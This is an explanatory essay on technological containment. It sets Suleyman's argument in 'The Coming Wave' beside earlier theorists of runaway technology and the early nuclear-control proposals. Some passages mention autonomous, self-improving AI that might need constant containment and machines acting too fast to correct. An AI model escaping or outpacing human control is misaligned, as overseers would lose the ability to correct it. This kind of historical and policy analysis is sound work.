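# Is the difficulty of containing powerful technologies new?

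## What does it mean to contain a technology, and what is said to be new?

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology, containment means the ability to control, limit or, if necessary, shut down a technology at any stage of its development or use. This sense of the word comes from *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, and Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher. The book argues that AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, will spread too widely for anyone to contain by present means, but that societies must still find a way to contain them. It is less clear how much of this is new. Rulers tried to hold back the printing press, and some of the scientists behind the atomic bomb were already warning about it in 1945.

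### Three abilities under one word

*An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025), a chapter reprinted by the publisher, gives the fullest definition of containment. Suleyman calls it the "overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", and adds that it sometimes includes stopping a technology from proliferating (spreading to more states, groups or individuals) in the first place. The definition therefore combines the abilities to stop a technology from spreading, limit what people do with it, and shut it down.

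A society can have one of these without the others. Nobody stopped the spread of the internal combustion engine, and no government could switch off its country's engines tomorrow without ruin, yet driving licences and emission rules limit their use almost everywhere. Nuclear weapons are nearly the opposite case, since few states have them, but how those states use them depends largely on their own restraint. In arms control, *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) similarly separates rules on how armies may use a technology in war from rules on its spread in peacetime, and dates the era of rules on spread to 1945.

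The distinction matters because Suleyman's own standard changes. In the first chapter of the book he writes that "controlling, curbing, or even stopping" the new technologies appears impossible. In *Containment for AI* (2024), a later essay, he asks for less, "not to stop the technology but keep it safe and controlled". He would seal off completely only such things as rogue malware and engineered pathogens. He also distances himself from George Kennan, the American diplomat whose policy of containing the Soviet Union made the word famous, though he wants an effort as broad as Kennan's. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he argued for government licences for powerful AI systems. A system of licences and audits might meet the essay's standard but fall far short of the one in the book's first chapter.

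In a passage that Wally Boston quotes in his summary, *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman describes containment as a set of interlinked technical, cultural, legal and political mechanisms for keeping societal control of technology. These mechanisms are meant to produce the ability that the other definition describes, but a country can have many of them and still have little control.

### Why technologies spread, on Suleyman's account

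Suleyman's history rests on the economic concept of a general-purpose technology. In a paper that circulated from 1992, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described these as technologies that many parts of the economy use, that keep improving, and that prompt further inventions in the industries that adopt them. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) gives steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet as examples. Suleyman uses "wave" to mean the worldwide spread of a generation of technologies around one general-purpose technology. Brad Worley reports in his Air University review, *The Coming Wave*, that Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies in the book, with a 25th in progress.

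Suleyman thinks the waves follow something close to a law, in which almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads. Demand leads makers to produce cheaper and better versions, which bring in more buyers. Suleyman counts one printing press in Europe in the 1440s, Gutenberg's in Mainz, and around 1,000 fifty years later. He also reports that Carl Benz sold 69 cars in the eight years after he built his first practical automobile in 1885, and that a little over a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. The law is partly true by definition, however, since people rarely call a technology foundational until it has spread. The claim also became stronger between the book and the essay, where "almost every" became "every".

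What Suleyman calls the containment problem includes both the spread of technologies and inventors' loss of control over what people do with them. Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, but most buyers wanted music. Alfred Nobel intended his explosives for mines and railways. Refrigerator makers did not intend to damage the ozone layer with chlorofluorocarbons. Suleyman calls such results "revenge effects" and argues that they grow as tools become more powerful and more people have them.

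Suleyman calls nuclear weapons "at best a very partial and uneasy exception" to the difficulty of containing technology. According to Dawn's review, *Tech's promise & peril*, he regards nuclear technology as the most contained in history, and attributes this to the nuclear powers' non-proliferation policy, fear of the weapons' effects, and their cost and complexity. But he does not consider the problem solved, because thousands of warheads remain, new states keep trying to build them, and the record of accidents and near misses runs from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to the disappearance of nuclear material from a US government employee's car in 2017. He is applying all three parts of his definition of containment, and nuclear weapons look much better contained if judged only by how many states have them.

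### The four features

The argument so far would also apply to electricity. Suleyman thinks the coming wave has four distinctive features that make it harder to contain.

Asymmetry is the power of a small group to do what once took an army or an industry. One of Suleyman's examples, retold in SuperSummary's study guide, is a band of Ukrainian programmers, drone hobbyists and soldiers who rigged drones with small explosives soon after the Russian invasion of February 2022 and took out vehicles and a supply base. His biological example is more alarming and less well supported. At a seminar on technology risks, an unnamed professor described the falling price of machines that print DNA and claimed that a single person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". Suleyman and Bhaskar report the claim and the audience's discomfort, but do not explain in that chapter how the professor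 reached the number.

Suleyman uses "hyper-evolution" to mean very fast development. According to figures Boston takes from the book, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $1 billion in 2003 to under $1,000 in 2022. Suleyman says the computation used to train large AI models grew a billionfold in a decade. He expects simulation to bring something like this pace to physical products as well. This makes regulation difficult, because a rule written for one generation of a product may come into force when people are using another.

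The third feature, omni-use, extends the older idea of dual use. A dual-use technology can serve both peaceful and harmful ends with the same materials, knowledge or equipment. The satellite navigation system GPS, a standard example, began as a military system and is now used more by civilians than by the military. Suleyman thinks "dual" understates the range of uses for AI. No one can list in advance all the uses of a system that can help with almost any task, so a regulator cannot simply permit the good ones and forbid the rest. He contrasts such a system with a single-task technology in a small niche, on which little else depends.

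Finally, autonomy is a system's capacity to act without a person's approval at each step. Autonomous systems can find strategies that their makers did not foresee. Suleyman also describes AI systems as beginning to conduct their own research and development, which would link autonomy to speed. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he has since raised the concern that a system could keep improving itself, so that people would have to contain it "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity", with every laboratory and government taking part.

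In the book's glossary these four are "unique characteristics" of the coming wave that "exacerbate" the challenge of containment. The two words do not quite fit together, since a unique characteristic has no counterpart in earlier technologies, while exacerbating a difficulty means worsening one that already exists.

### Not possible, and yet necessary

The first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and a later one "Containment Must Be Possible". The first title is a forecast, made on the grounds that technologies have nearly always spread, that these ones have features that help them spread, and that the people who could hold them back have strong reasons not to. States compete, researchers publish openly, no central authority decides what gets built, and an enormous amount of money is at stake. Boston cites the book's figure, from the consultancy PwC, that AI might add $15.7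 trillion to the world economy by 2030.

Suleyman argues that containment is necessary because of what he calls the dilemma. Unchecked, the technologies may put engineered pandemics and devastating cyberattacks within many people's reach, but governments that clamp down hard enough to prevent this may need to watch everyone all the time. He argues that giving up on new technology would also fail, because stagnant societies lose the capacity to solve their problems and tend to collapse. That leaves a "narrow path" between openness and closure, which he thinks societies can stay on only through containment.

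Taken strictly, the two chapter titles contradict each other, since nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. But Suleyman and Bhaskar say only that containment is not possible "on the face of it", or from where we stand today, and Suleyman says he would like nothing more than to be wrong. The sensible reading is that no existing institution can contain the technology and that someone needs to build one that can. That position is coherent, but its second half is a demand. The harm that failure would cause is a reason to try, but it isn't evidence of how likely we are to succeed.

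Suleyman's plan has ten steps: more work on technical safety; audits; slowing development through scarce inputs and export controls; drawing critics into building the technology; companies that pursue a purpose beyond profit; governments that build technology themselves; international treaties; a more cautious culture among researchers; popular movements; and coherence among all of these. Most countries already regulate cars, planes and medicines with some success, which raises the question of why so many steps are needed. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman's The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes him calling this appeal to regulation "the classic pessimism-averse answer". Pessimism aversion is his name for the habit, common among elites, of looking away from dark possibilities. This is a weak argument, because it suggests why people might believe in regulation without showing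 that they are wrong. He gives a better reply in his essay, where he accepts that regulation is necessary but says it is not enough without technical safeguards and international cooperation.

### What the reviewers answered

Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, in *AI's Wave* (2024), a review for *Issues in Science and Technology*, found Suleyman's warning serious but his remedies naive. They say professional historians of technology would call the wave metaphor simplistic. They do not name a historian or develop the objection, but one clear weakness of the metaphor is that a wave moves by itself, whereas people decide whether to build, buy or ban a machine. They criticize his ten steps in more detail. Suleyman wants an "Apollo program" for AI safety, and they respond with the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. The moon landing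 was a daunting problem, but it had a clear goal. They think international AI safety is more like poverty, and that money would not solve it. They acknowledge that lawmakers in Europe and the United States had begun to act along the lines of some of his proposals.

Scott Shapiro, reviewing the book for the Guardian (2023), was more doubtful about the danger itself. He pointed out that AI has had "winters", long periods when progress stalled and funding dried up, and that another would give societies time to adapt. None has come in the three years since he wrote. His other reason has held up better. In 2018 a scientist in China announced the birth of twins whose genes he had altered. He was universally condemned, and a court sent him to prison for three years. Shapiro knew of no similar case since. Ordinary law and public disgust can thus slow the worst applications of a technology. But they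 did not affect the spread of gene editing, and spread is the part of containment that worries Suleyman most.

Shapiro also asks why companies would divert a fifth of their research budgets to safety, as Suleyman proposes, and who would enforce an anti-proliferation treaty. Worley, a US Air Force captain, argues that the book overstates the threat and that most of the ten steps are "largely unattainable". Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood, in their 2025 review of *The Coming Wave*, disagree with Worley about the threat. They accept the containment problem but object to relying on nation-states to solve it. They argue that if anyone can eventually use American or Chinese advances, no single nation-state can contain them, and that containment would require states to give up some sovereignty. These objections mostly concern the size of the danger and the quality of the plan. The reviewers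 say less about precedent, though Mitcham and Fuchs liken Suleyman to the founders of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

### Three senses of "new"

Suleyman presents the containment problem as an old one, writing of the coming wave, "This one is just the latest." He illustrates the problem with Gutenberg, Edison and Nobel. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment* lists earlier attempts at containment from his book: restrictions on the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle (a device that sped up weaving), and the resistance to foreign technology in Tokugawa Japan and in China under the Qianlong emperor. Suleyman concludes that none of them worked in the long run, though he grants that planes crash less often than they did and that cars have become safer.

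He does make a narrower claim about how people discuss technology. Despite all the books and debates about technology, he says, "you rarely hear anything about containing it", and even its harshest critics avoid the language of hard containment. Readers can check this against what earlier critics wrote. His larger claims are about the technologies themselves, which he says get cheaper and spread faster than any in history, and threaten to fail "faster and on a wider scale than anything witnessed before".

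"New" can therefore mean three things. The containment problem is new as an idea if nobody had noticed it before, new in kind if its causes are of a type that earlier technologies did not have, and new in degree if its causes are old but have grown stronger. Of the four features, autonomy is the most natural candidate for being new in kind, because a plough or a warhead does not choose its own strategy. Speed and asymmetry seem more like differences of degree, and so perhaps does omni-use, since people also found many uses for electricity. The line between kind and degree is not sharp, because a difference of degree can become so large that the old methods of control stop working, and for a regulator that may be as bad as a new kind of problem.

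The history of the book shows how an old containment problem can take on a new scale. Church authorities condemned and burned heretical writings when scribes still copied every page by hand, so the idea that dangerous texts spread and need control predates Gutenberg's press. But on Suleyman's figures, medieval France and Italy each produced a few hundred thousand manuscripts in a century, and a hundred years later each was producing around 400,000 books a year. Annual output had grown roughly a hundredfold, so a censor in 1550 faced the same problem as his predecessors but had far more books to find.

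## What did earlier writers on technology say about losing control of it?

Nearly fifty years before *The Coming Wave*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) complained in *Autonomous Technology* that observers kept discovering technology and announcing it as new. He found the theme of "technics-out-of-control", a phrase from his subtitle, in writers from Thomas Carlyle and Ralph Waldo Emerson to George Orwell and Kurt Vonnegut. The idea was already old, but these writers disagreed about what people were losing control of. Some feared that nobody could stop machines from multiplying. Others feared effects that people could not foresee or correct in time, or thought that people were ceasing to choose what technology was for.

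### Machines that evolve and laws that lag

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its argument to machinery. He wrote that machines had developed far faster than any animal or plant, through a process like natural selection in which people keep the better machines and discard the worse. Machines need people to build more of them, but in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) Butler argued that they still have a reproductive system, just as red clover does even though it needs the bumblebee to reproduce. He predicted that as people came to depend on machines for their living, more of them would spend their lives tending machines, until machines had roughly the same position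 over people that people now have over horses and dogs.

Butler argued that people come to depend on machines through a series of improvements, each of which meets some human wish. His argument doesn't assume that machines have desires. He concluded that people should destroy every machine immediately, and that if they could no longer do so, their servitude had already begun. In *Erewhon*, the inhabitants have fought a civil war and destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. The letter is satire, but it describes a real way people can become too dependent on a technology to shut it down.

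Winner objects that evolutionary theorists of technology begin with categories that leave out deliberate human choice, then report as a discovery that the human role has shrunk. This objection applies only partly to Butler, since people in his story choose at every step but never get to choose the overall result.

In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn divided culture into its material part, such as tools and buildings, and the laws and customs that have to adjust to it. Inventions combine earlier inventions, so new ones appear faster as the stock grows. Laws and customs adjust later, and Ogburn called the delay "cultural lag". His best example is the industrial accident. American employers' liability law had developed when tools were simple, and it required an injured worker to sue and prove that the employer was at fault. Factory machinery had made serious accidents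 common by about 1870, but states did not begin passing effective compensation laws until around 1910, and in the meantime workers and their families bore most of the cost.

Ogburn is the least gloomy of these writers because he thinks society does eventually gain control of a technology. He sees the difficulty as one of timing, an idea David Collingridge later made central to his own account. Ogburn's word "lag" also implies a judgment that technology sets the pace and the law ought to catch up, when a legislature might equally well decide to delay the technology.

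### Ellul's self-augmenting technique

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul went much further in *La Technique* (1954), translated as *The Technological Society*. By "technique" he meant all the rationally developed methods that are the most efficient available in any field, including advertising and administration as well as engines. He argued that technique grows by itself, a process he called self-augmentation. A new method in one field makes others possible elsewhere, as the internal combustion engine did for the car and the submarine. Because discoveries combine, their number grows geometrically. People are still necessary, but almost any trained person will do, because once the earlier discoveries have been made, somebody will make the next one.

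Ellul thought that choice disappears when two methods compete, because people take the more efficient one. He refused to call this a choice, since a machine could make the same comparison. He accepted that governments fund some research and not other research, but said that these decisions make no difference to technique as a whole.

Winner, who admired Ellul, lists several mistakes in his argument. Ellul treats science and technique as identical, describes the growth of knowledge as a smooth accumulation when historians have found conflict and changes of direction, and fails to distinguish inventing a thing from putting it to use. The last mistake matters most for containment. Hero of Alexandria built a working steam device in antiquity, but it remained a toy. In Winner's reconstruction, self-augmentation needs three conditions: people everywhere who want new techniques, organized groups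 who search for them, and a stock of existing techniques to build on. Ellul's law then holds only under these conditions, and the first depends on what people want, which can change.

There is some evidence that inventions are hard to prevent. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber found that the telegraph, the telephone, photography and the periodic law of the elements each had two or more independent discoverers at about the same time. If Alexander Graham Bell had not produced the telephone in 1876, Elisha Gray or someone else would have done so soon after. Simultaneous discovery makes it harder to contain a technology by silencing its inventor. It is much weaker evidence about adoption, because a society can still refuse to use what several people have invented.

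### Wiener on speed, Jonas on foresight

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried, among other things, about the spread of technology. In a 1947 passage that Winner quotes, he considered suppressing his own field but decided that he could not, because if responsible researchers withdrew, development would pass to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers".

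In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener warned that machines could act too fast for people to correct them. He was answering the claim that a machine can do only what its makers put into it and so can never escape their control. He pointed to Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which had learned from its games until it could beat Samuel. Samuel could in principle have worked out why the program made a given move, but a person who needs an hour to understand a decision cannot correct a machine that acts on it in a second. People must therefore get the machine's purpose right before they start it. Wiener illustrated the danger with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive exactly that sum as compensation for their son's death in a factory. His argument covers any fast process that people cannot interrupt,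 although writers now apply it mostly to AI systems that act on their own.

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, wrote about much slower processes. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that earlier ethics dealt with neighbours and contemporaries because human actions seldom affected anyone else. Technology now affects the whole biosphere and people not yet born, and our ability to predict has not grown as fast as our power to act. Small steps also add up and gain momentum, so we have much less freedom after the first one. Jonas described three levels of power. The first is power over nature, which Francis Bacon had wanted. The second is the hold that this power gains over its users. The third is power over that power, which people still had to acquire.

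Jonas also argued that when an action might destroy the conditions of human life, a credible prediction of disaster should count for more than an equally credible prediction of benefit. But inaction can be disastrous too. A society that gave up artificial fertilizer out of caution might starve, and his rule gives no way to choose when both acting and not acting could be catastrophic.

### Winner's three mechanisms

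In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner asks when three common beliefs about technology fail: that people know best what they have made, that they firmly control it, and that it is a neutral means to their ends. He does not think that machines have wills. He writes that the car does not drive itself, but that the relation between the driver and the car is not what we suppose. He describes three ways that relation comes to differ from what we suppose.

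He calls one of them drift. Its clearest illustration is Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in the Sevettijärvi region of northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought in a snowmobile for fishing trips. Herders soon adopted it because it let them finish the annual roundup in a single operation. They no longer stayed with their animals through the winter, so tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because being chased by snowmobiles strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles cost money to buy and run, and many families sold their reindeer and left herding altogether. Within a few years, a highly egalitarian society became a stratified one. The Skolts had deliberately chosen a faster way to herd reindeer, but nobody had chosen these other changes.

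Philosophers have long known that people cannot fully control the consequences of their actions, and Winner quotes the Athenian lawgiver Solon to that effect. He thinks modern societies also neglect consequences they could foresee. Planners could easily have predicted the rising noise of cities, for example, but did not try. Winner calls unintended consequences "not not intended" because hardly anyone designs a technology to prevent them. People expect an invention to bring benefits that nobody can foresee, and they accept unforeseen harms in return. This also causes problems for democratic politics, which relies on people organizing to defend their interests. The people a technology will hurt often find out only afterwards, when all they can ask for is compensation.

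Winner calls a second mechanism the technological imperative. A technology works only if its surroundings supply what it needs, as cars need roads, fuel and mechanics. Winner borrows a longer example from the economic historian David Landes. Textile machines in the industrial revolution raised the demand for coal and steam engines, the engines and machines required iron, making iron required more coal, and moving all of it required railways and steamships, which used still more iron and coal. A society that adopts the first technology comes under pressure to supply the others, including some that it never foresaw. "Imperative" is a strong word for this, because people must have power stations only if they want electric light. But that condition stops mattering in practice when hospitals and water pumps run on the same current. Other writers call this process entrenchment, meaning that so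 many things come to depend on a technology that changing it becomes very expensive.

His most original idea is reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". For example, American colleges wanted a way to judge applicants and adopted multiple-choice tests that a computer could score. These tests did not measure writing, but teachers prepared their pupils for them, and so the tests redefined the education they were meant to measure. By the 1970s, people were concerned that basic writing skills were getting worse.

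Winner thinks large organizations do the same thing on a larger scale. They may gain control of their markets or their regulators, and advertise to create the needs they serve. They may also announce a crisis that only their growth can solve, as when power companies promoted appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy shortage. An organization that has finished its task may look for another. After putting men on the moon, NASA proposed a space shuttle, missions to the planets and colonies on asteroids.

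Winner offers these cases as illustrations. He suggests that someone could test the theory by asking how much of the US federal budget follows this pattern rather than the ordinary one, in which people choose an end and then find the means, but he does not carry out the test. Some of his own cases count against the theory. NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent in 1975, and Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971, although its supporters had made every argument that Winner describes. Organizations certainly try to change public goals to suit themselves, but the book does not establish how often they succeed.

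Langdon Winner prefers the term "somnambulism" to "determinism". He argues that people sleepwalk through decisions about technology that shape their lives as much as laws do, and he wants them to debate new technologies as they would debate legislation. This view leads him to an unusual reading of *Frankenstein*, in which the inventor's neglect is what goes wrong. Mary Shelley's inventor runs out of the laboratory as soon as the creature opens its eyes, and the creature, still harmless, has to find its own way in the world.

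### How much of this is containment?

The table groups the six writers by what they thought escapes control and compares this with the three abilities in Suleyman's definition: stopping a technology's spread, limiting its use, and shutting it down.

| Author | What escapes | How | Ability at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Spread | People improve machines and come to need them | Stopping spread, shutting down |
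| Ogburn | Effects | Laws adjust later than inventions | Limiting use |
| Ellul | Spread and ends | Techniques combine, and efficiency settles every choice | Stopping spread; the loss of ends is outside the definition |
| Wiener | Spread (1947), effects (1960) | Others will build it; machines act too fast to correct | Stopping spread, shutting down in time |
| Jonas | Effects | Power reaches further than prediction | Limiting use in advance |
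| Winner | Effects and ends | Drift, technological imperatives, reverse adaptation | Limiting use, shutting down; the loss of ends is outside the definition |

Worries about a technology's spread and effects fit Suleyman's definition of containment well, but the worry about ends does not. A government could license every power station and be able to switch each one off, yet still decide how much electricity the country needs by asking the power companies. It would have containment in Suleyman's sense and still have Winner's problem. The two are connected, though, because containment assumes a controller that has its own purposes and can hold the technology to them. A regulator that gradually adopts the aims of the industry it regulates may keep all its legal powers but no longer want to use them.

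Suleyman's remark that even the harshest critics avoid the language of hard containment is therefore about half right. Earlier writers gave many warnings, and these covered everything he means by the containment problem. But of the six discussed here, only Butler proposed getting rid of a technology, and he meant it as a joke. Jonas wanted restraint and Winner wanted public debate, but neither designed anything like an inspection system or a treaty.

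### The case against runaway technology

Most of these writers lean towards technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. People have objected to this view for as long as the warnings have been made. Winner himself quotes Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, who wrote that "men may be captives, but only of other men." Melman disliked talk of people being controlled by their weapons because it took attention away from the officials who ordered them.

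From the 1980s, historians and sociologists turned this complaint into a research programme, often called the social shaping of technology. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied the bicycle. They found that the modern design emerged from competing designs and disagreements among groups of riders, although in hindsight it looks like the inevitable result of steady improvement on the high-wheeled penny-farthing. Athletic young men liked the high wheel because it was fast and risky, and many women and older people disliked it for the same reason. Air-filled tyres were introduced to reduce vibration, and sporting cyclists laughed at them until bicycles fitted with them won races.

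*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) describes a case that is even harder to reconcile with Ellul's claim that people automatically choose the more efficient method. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. By then they had replaced the skilled moulders who had organized a union, which was what he wanted.

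In *How Machines Make History* (1988), the historian of technology Thomas Misa offered an explanation for scholars' persistent disagreement. He observed that determinism tends to appear in studies of whole societies over long periods, while studies of single firms or inventors tend to find choice and accident. The scale of a study therefore accounts for much of what its author attributes to technology. This fits Ellul, who says in the preface to his American edition that individual action is not discernible at the most general level of analysis. Ellul could still be right, because some patterns are visible only at that level, but being unable to see individual choices there does not show that none were made.

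The British historian David Edgerton objected to the choice of examples. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he argued that most histories of technology are about invention, and that a history of what people actually used would look quite different. The German army of the Second World War, for example, depended on enormous numbers of horses. Most inventions fail, and most successful ones had alternatives that would have worked nearly as well. A writer who considers only the technologies that spread widely will therefore overestimate how often technologies spread.

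### What survives

Determinists can reply without denying that people make choices. Winner accepts that looking for the people behind a machine is a useful corrective to naive determinism, but he argues that, taken literally, this approach implies that the machine itself does not matter and that knowing who wanted it explains everything. His counterexample is a tomato harvester that University of California researchers began developing in the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s some 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Two scholars who studied the case concluded that the inventors had not wanted to drive out small farms. People made choices throughout, and the research system had long favoured big growers, but no one chose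 the overall outcome.

Winner also separates the decision whether to have a technology at all from later decisions about its design. Social-shaping studies are strongest on design. They show that the bicycle could have looked different, but they offer less help with the question of whether people could have rejected it altogether. A choice made by a few people can also be something everyone else has to live with and cannot change. When a supertanker breaks up on the rocks, Winner writes, somebody did choose the design of the ship, but "we do not remember having been consulted".

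Few historians of technology now defend strict determinism, yet it remains the ordinary way of talking about AI. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) uses the example of US senator Bernie Sanders, who in a video of October 2025 treated the transformation of the economy by AI as settled and asked only who would gain and who would lose. The article suggests that he may be a victim of "false consciousness", the Marxist term for not knowing one's own real motives. That seems unfair, since he names the billionaires who stand to profit and proposes a 32-hour week and higher taxes on the wealthy. But all the choices he discusses come after the technology has arrived. The article also quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say that believing technology drives history has real consequences even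 if the belief is false. Wiener's reasoning in 1947 shows how. If every capable researcher thinks that someone worse will do the work anyway, each has a reason to do it, and the prediction comes true.

The historians' evidence is consistent with a weak form of technological determinism, but not with the strong claim that technology obeys laws of its own which no decision can alter. In a passage that Winner quotes, the economist Robert Heilbroner describes the weaker determinism as a problem of particular periods, when the forces of technical change are strong and the agencies that might guide them are still rudimentary. On this view, people lose control gradually and through their own choices. Any Skolt family could have declined the first snowmobile. But once the reindeer had gone wild and only organized groups of snowmobiles could round them up, a family that went back to skis could no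 longer gather its own herd.

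## What did the people who built the atomic bomb understand about controlling it?

Unlike Jonas and Winner, some of the physicists behind the atomic bomb and the officials they advised tried to design an institution that could contain a technology. They began in 1939 by trying to keep a discovery out of print, and by 1946 they were proposing an international body to own the world's uranium. Most of their proposals addressed a weakness in an earlier one, so the sequence shows what they learned about control.

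### Szilard tries to keep fission quiet

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear chain reactions before anyone knew how to start one. In such a reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split more atoms. Szilard patented the idea in the 1930s and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium. The prospect of a bomb now depended on how many neutrons each split atom released on average, which several laboratories could measure. If the average was well above one, a chain reaction was possible.

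In February 1939 Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris group was likely to make the same measurement, and suggested that physicists not publish such results. In March, Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working in separate teams at Columbia University, both found that fission releases neutrons. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Joliot-Curie, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski published their own finding in *Nature* the same month. When Szilard's allies cabled to ask them to withhold further results, they answered that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work. The Columbia physicists then let the journal publish their papers, and on 22 April the Paris group published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. Within days the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck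 wrote to the German military about a possible new explosive.

Szilard's scheme needed everyone's consent, so one refusal was enough to end it. He was asking scientists to give up credit for a discovery that somebody else would soon make anyway, a difficulty that Kroeber's cases of simultaneous invention would lead us to expect.

Secrecy worked better once war had made physicists afraid of helping Germany. Wu (1972) points out in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that American nuclear scientists adopted secrecy themselves, well before the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. In 1940 Fermi held back a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a misleading result for graphite and relied on scarce heavy water. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing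 work on fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

By then Szilard had, in a sense, reversed his position. Fearing a German bomb, he spent much of 1939 pressing the US government to start its own programme.

### Warnings from inside the project

By 1944 some people in the project were thinking less about Germany than about the Soviet Union. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr expected a postwar arms race unless the United States and Britain approached Stalin before they had a finished weapon, because an offer made afterwards might look like a threat. He made this argument to Winston Churchill in May and to Franklin Roosevelt in August.

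*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) is a history of these efforts written for people who work on AI policy. It describes Bohr's memorandum to Roosevelt as strong on principle but empty of detail. Bohr wanted a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement or what would happen to existing weapons. He thought he had impressed Roosevelt when they met, but he had mainly made the president wonder whether he was a security risk. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes". That September, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret.

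Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, reached a similar view for more practical reasons. In September 1944 they told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that other countries could catch up in three or four years and that the United States could not monopolize the raw materials. They recommended sharing the science with every country while keeping manufacturing and military details secret. Bohr had relied on openness to create trust, but Bush and Conant also recommended giving an international organization the right to inspect.

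In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and the chairman, James Franck, wrote what became known as the Franck Report. They argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, since the basic science was widely known and other countries could find uranium. They saw no prospect of a defence against the bomb, so safety would have to come from political agreement. They also thought that if the United States dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would find it hard to trust an American proposal to ban it. They suggested first demonstrating it to foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island. Days later a panel of four leading project scientists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, reported that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

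After Hiroshima these ideas spread quickly. In polls from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, but 90 per cent thought other countries would soon have it anyway. By October, Wu reports, policymakers accepted that no country could keep a monopoly for long and that the early steps in making nuclear material were the same for peaceful and military purposes.

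### Why the Board of Consultants distrusted inspection

In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy on international control, which meant placing atomic energy under a binding international authority. Acheson added a Board of Consultants under David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power agency. Oppenheimer taught the other members the physics and drafted most of their report. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, finished in March, was the most detailed American plan of the period.

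The Board thought promises and inspections would fail to stop countries with their own atomic energy programs from making bombs, mainly for a technical reason. A country that wants nuclear power takes much the same steps as one that wants a bomb. It mines uranium, refines it, and may then concentrate the isotope uranium-235 or make plutonium in a reactor. An inspector at a uranium mine would therefore see nothing illegal and would have to guess what the owners meant to do with the ore several stages later. Inspectors in the refineries and reactors would face the same problem.

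The Board also thought inspection would be hard to staff. Inspectors would have to cover every stage in every country and understand the field as well as the engineers they were checking. Capable physicists would not want to do police work, and an inspectorate that did no research would be slow to recognize new ways of cheating. Large numbers of foreign inspectors would cause resentment, which the Board expected to be as strong in the United States as elsewhere. Countries would also go on competing, and each would have a reason to start a secret programme because it would suspect the others of hiding something.

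### Ownership as an alarm

The Board proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, which would itself do the "dangerous" work, meaning any activity that contributed substantially to making bombs. The Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, the plants that separated uranium-235, and the reactors that made plutonium, and it would do research on atomic explosives. Countries could keep "safe" activities, such as small research reactors, the production of radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and power stations running on fuel that the Authority had treated to make it unsuitable for weapons. The Authority would license and inspect these activities, and the Board expected the line between safe and dangerous to be revised as knowledge advanced.

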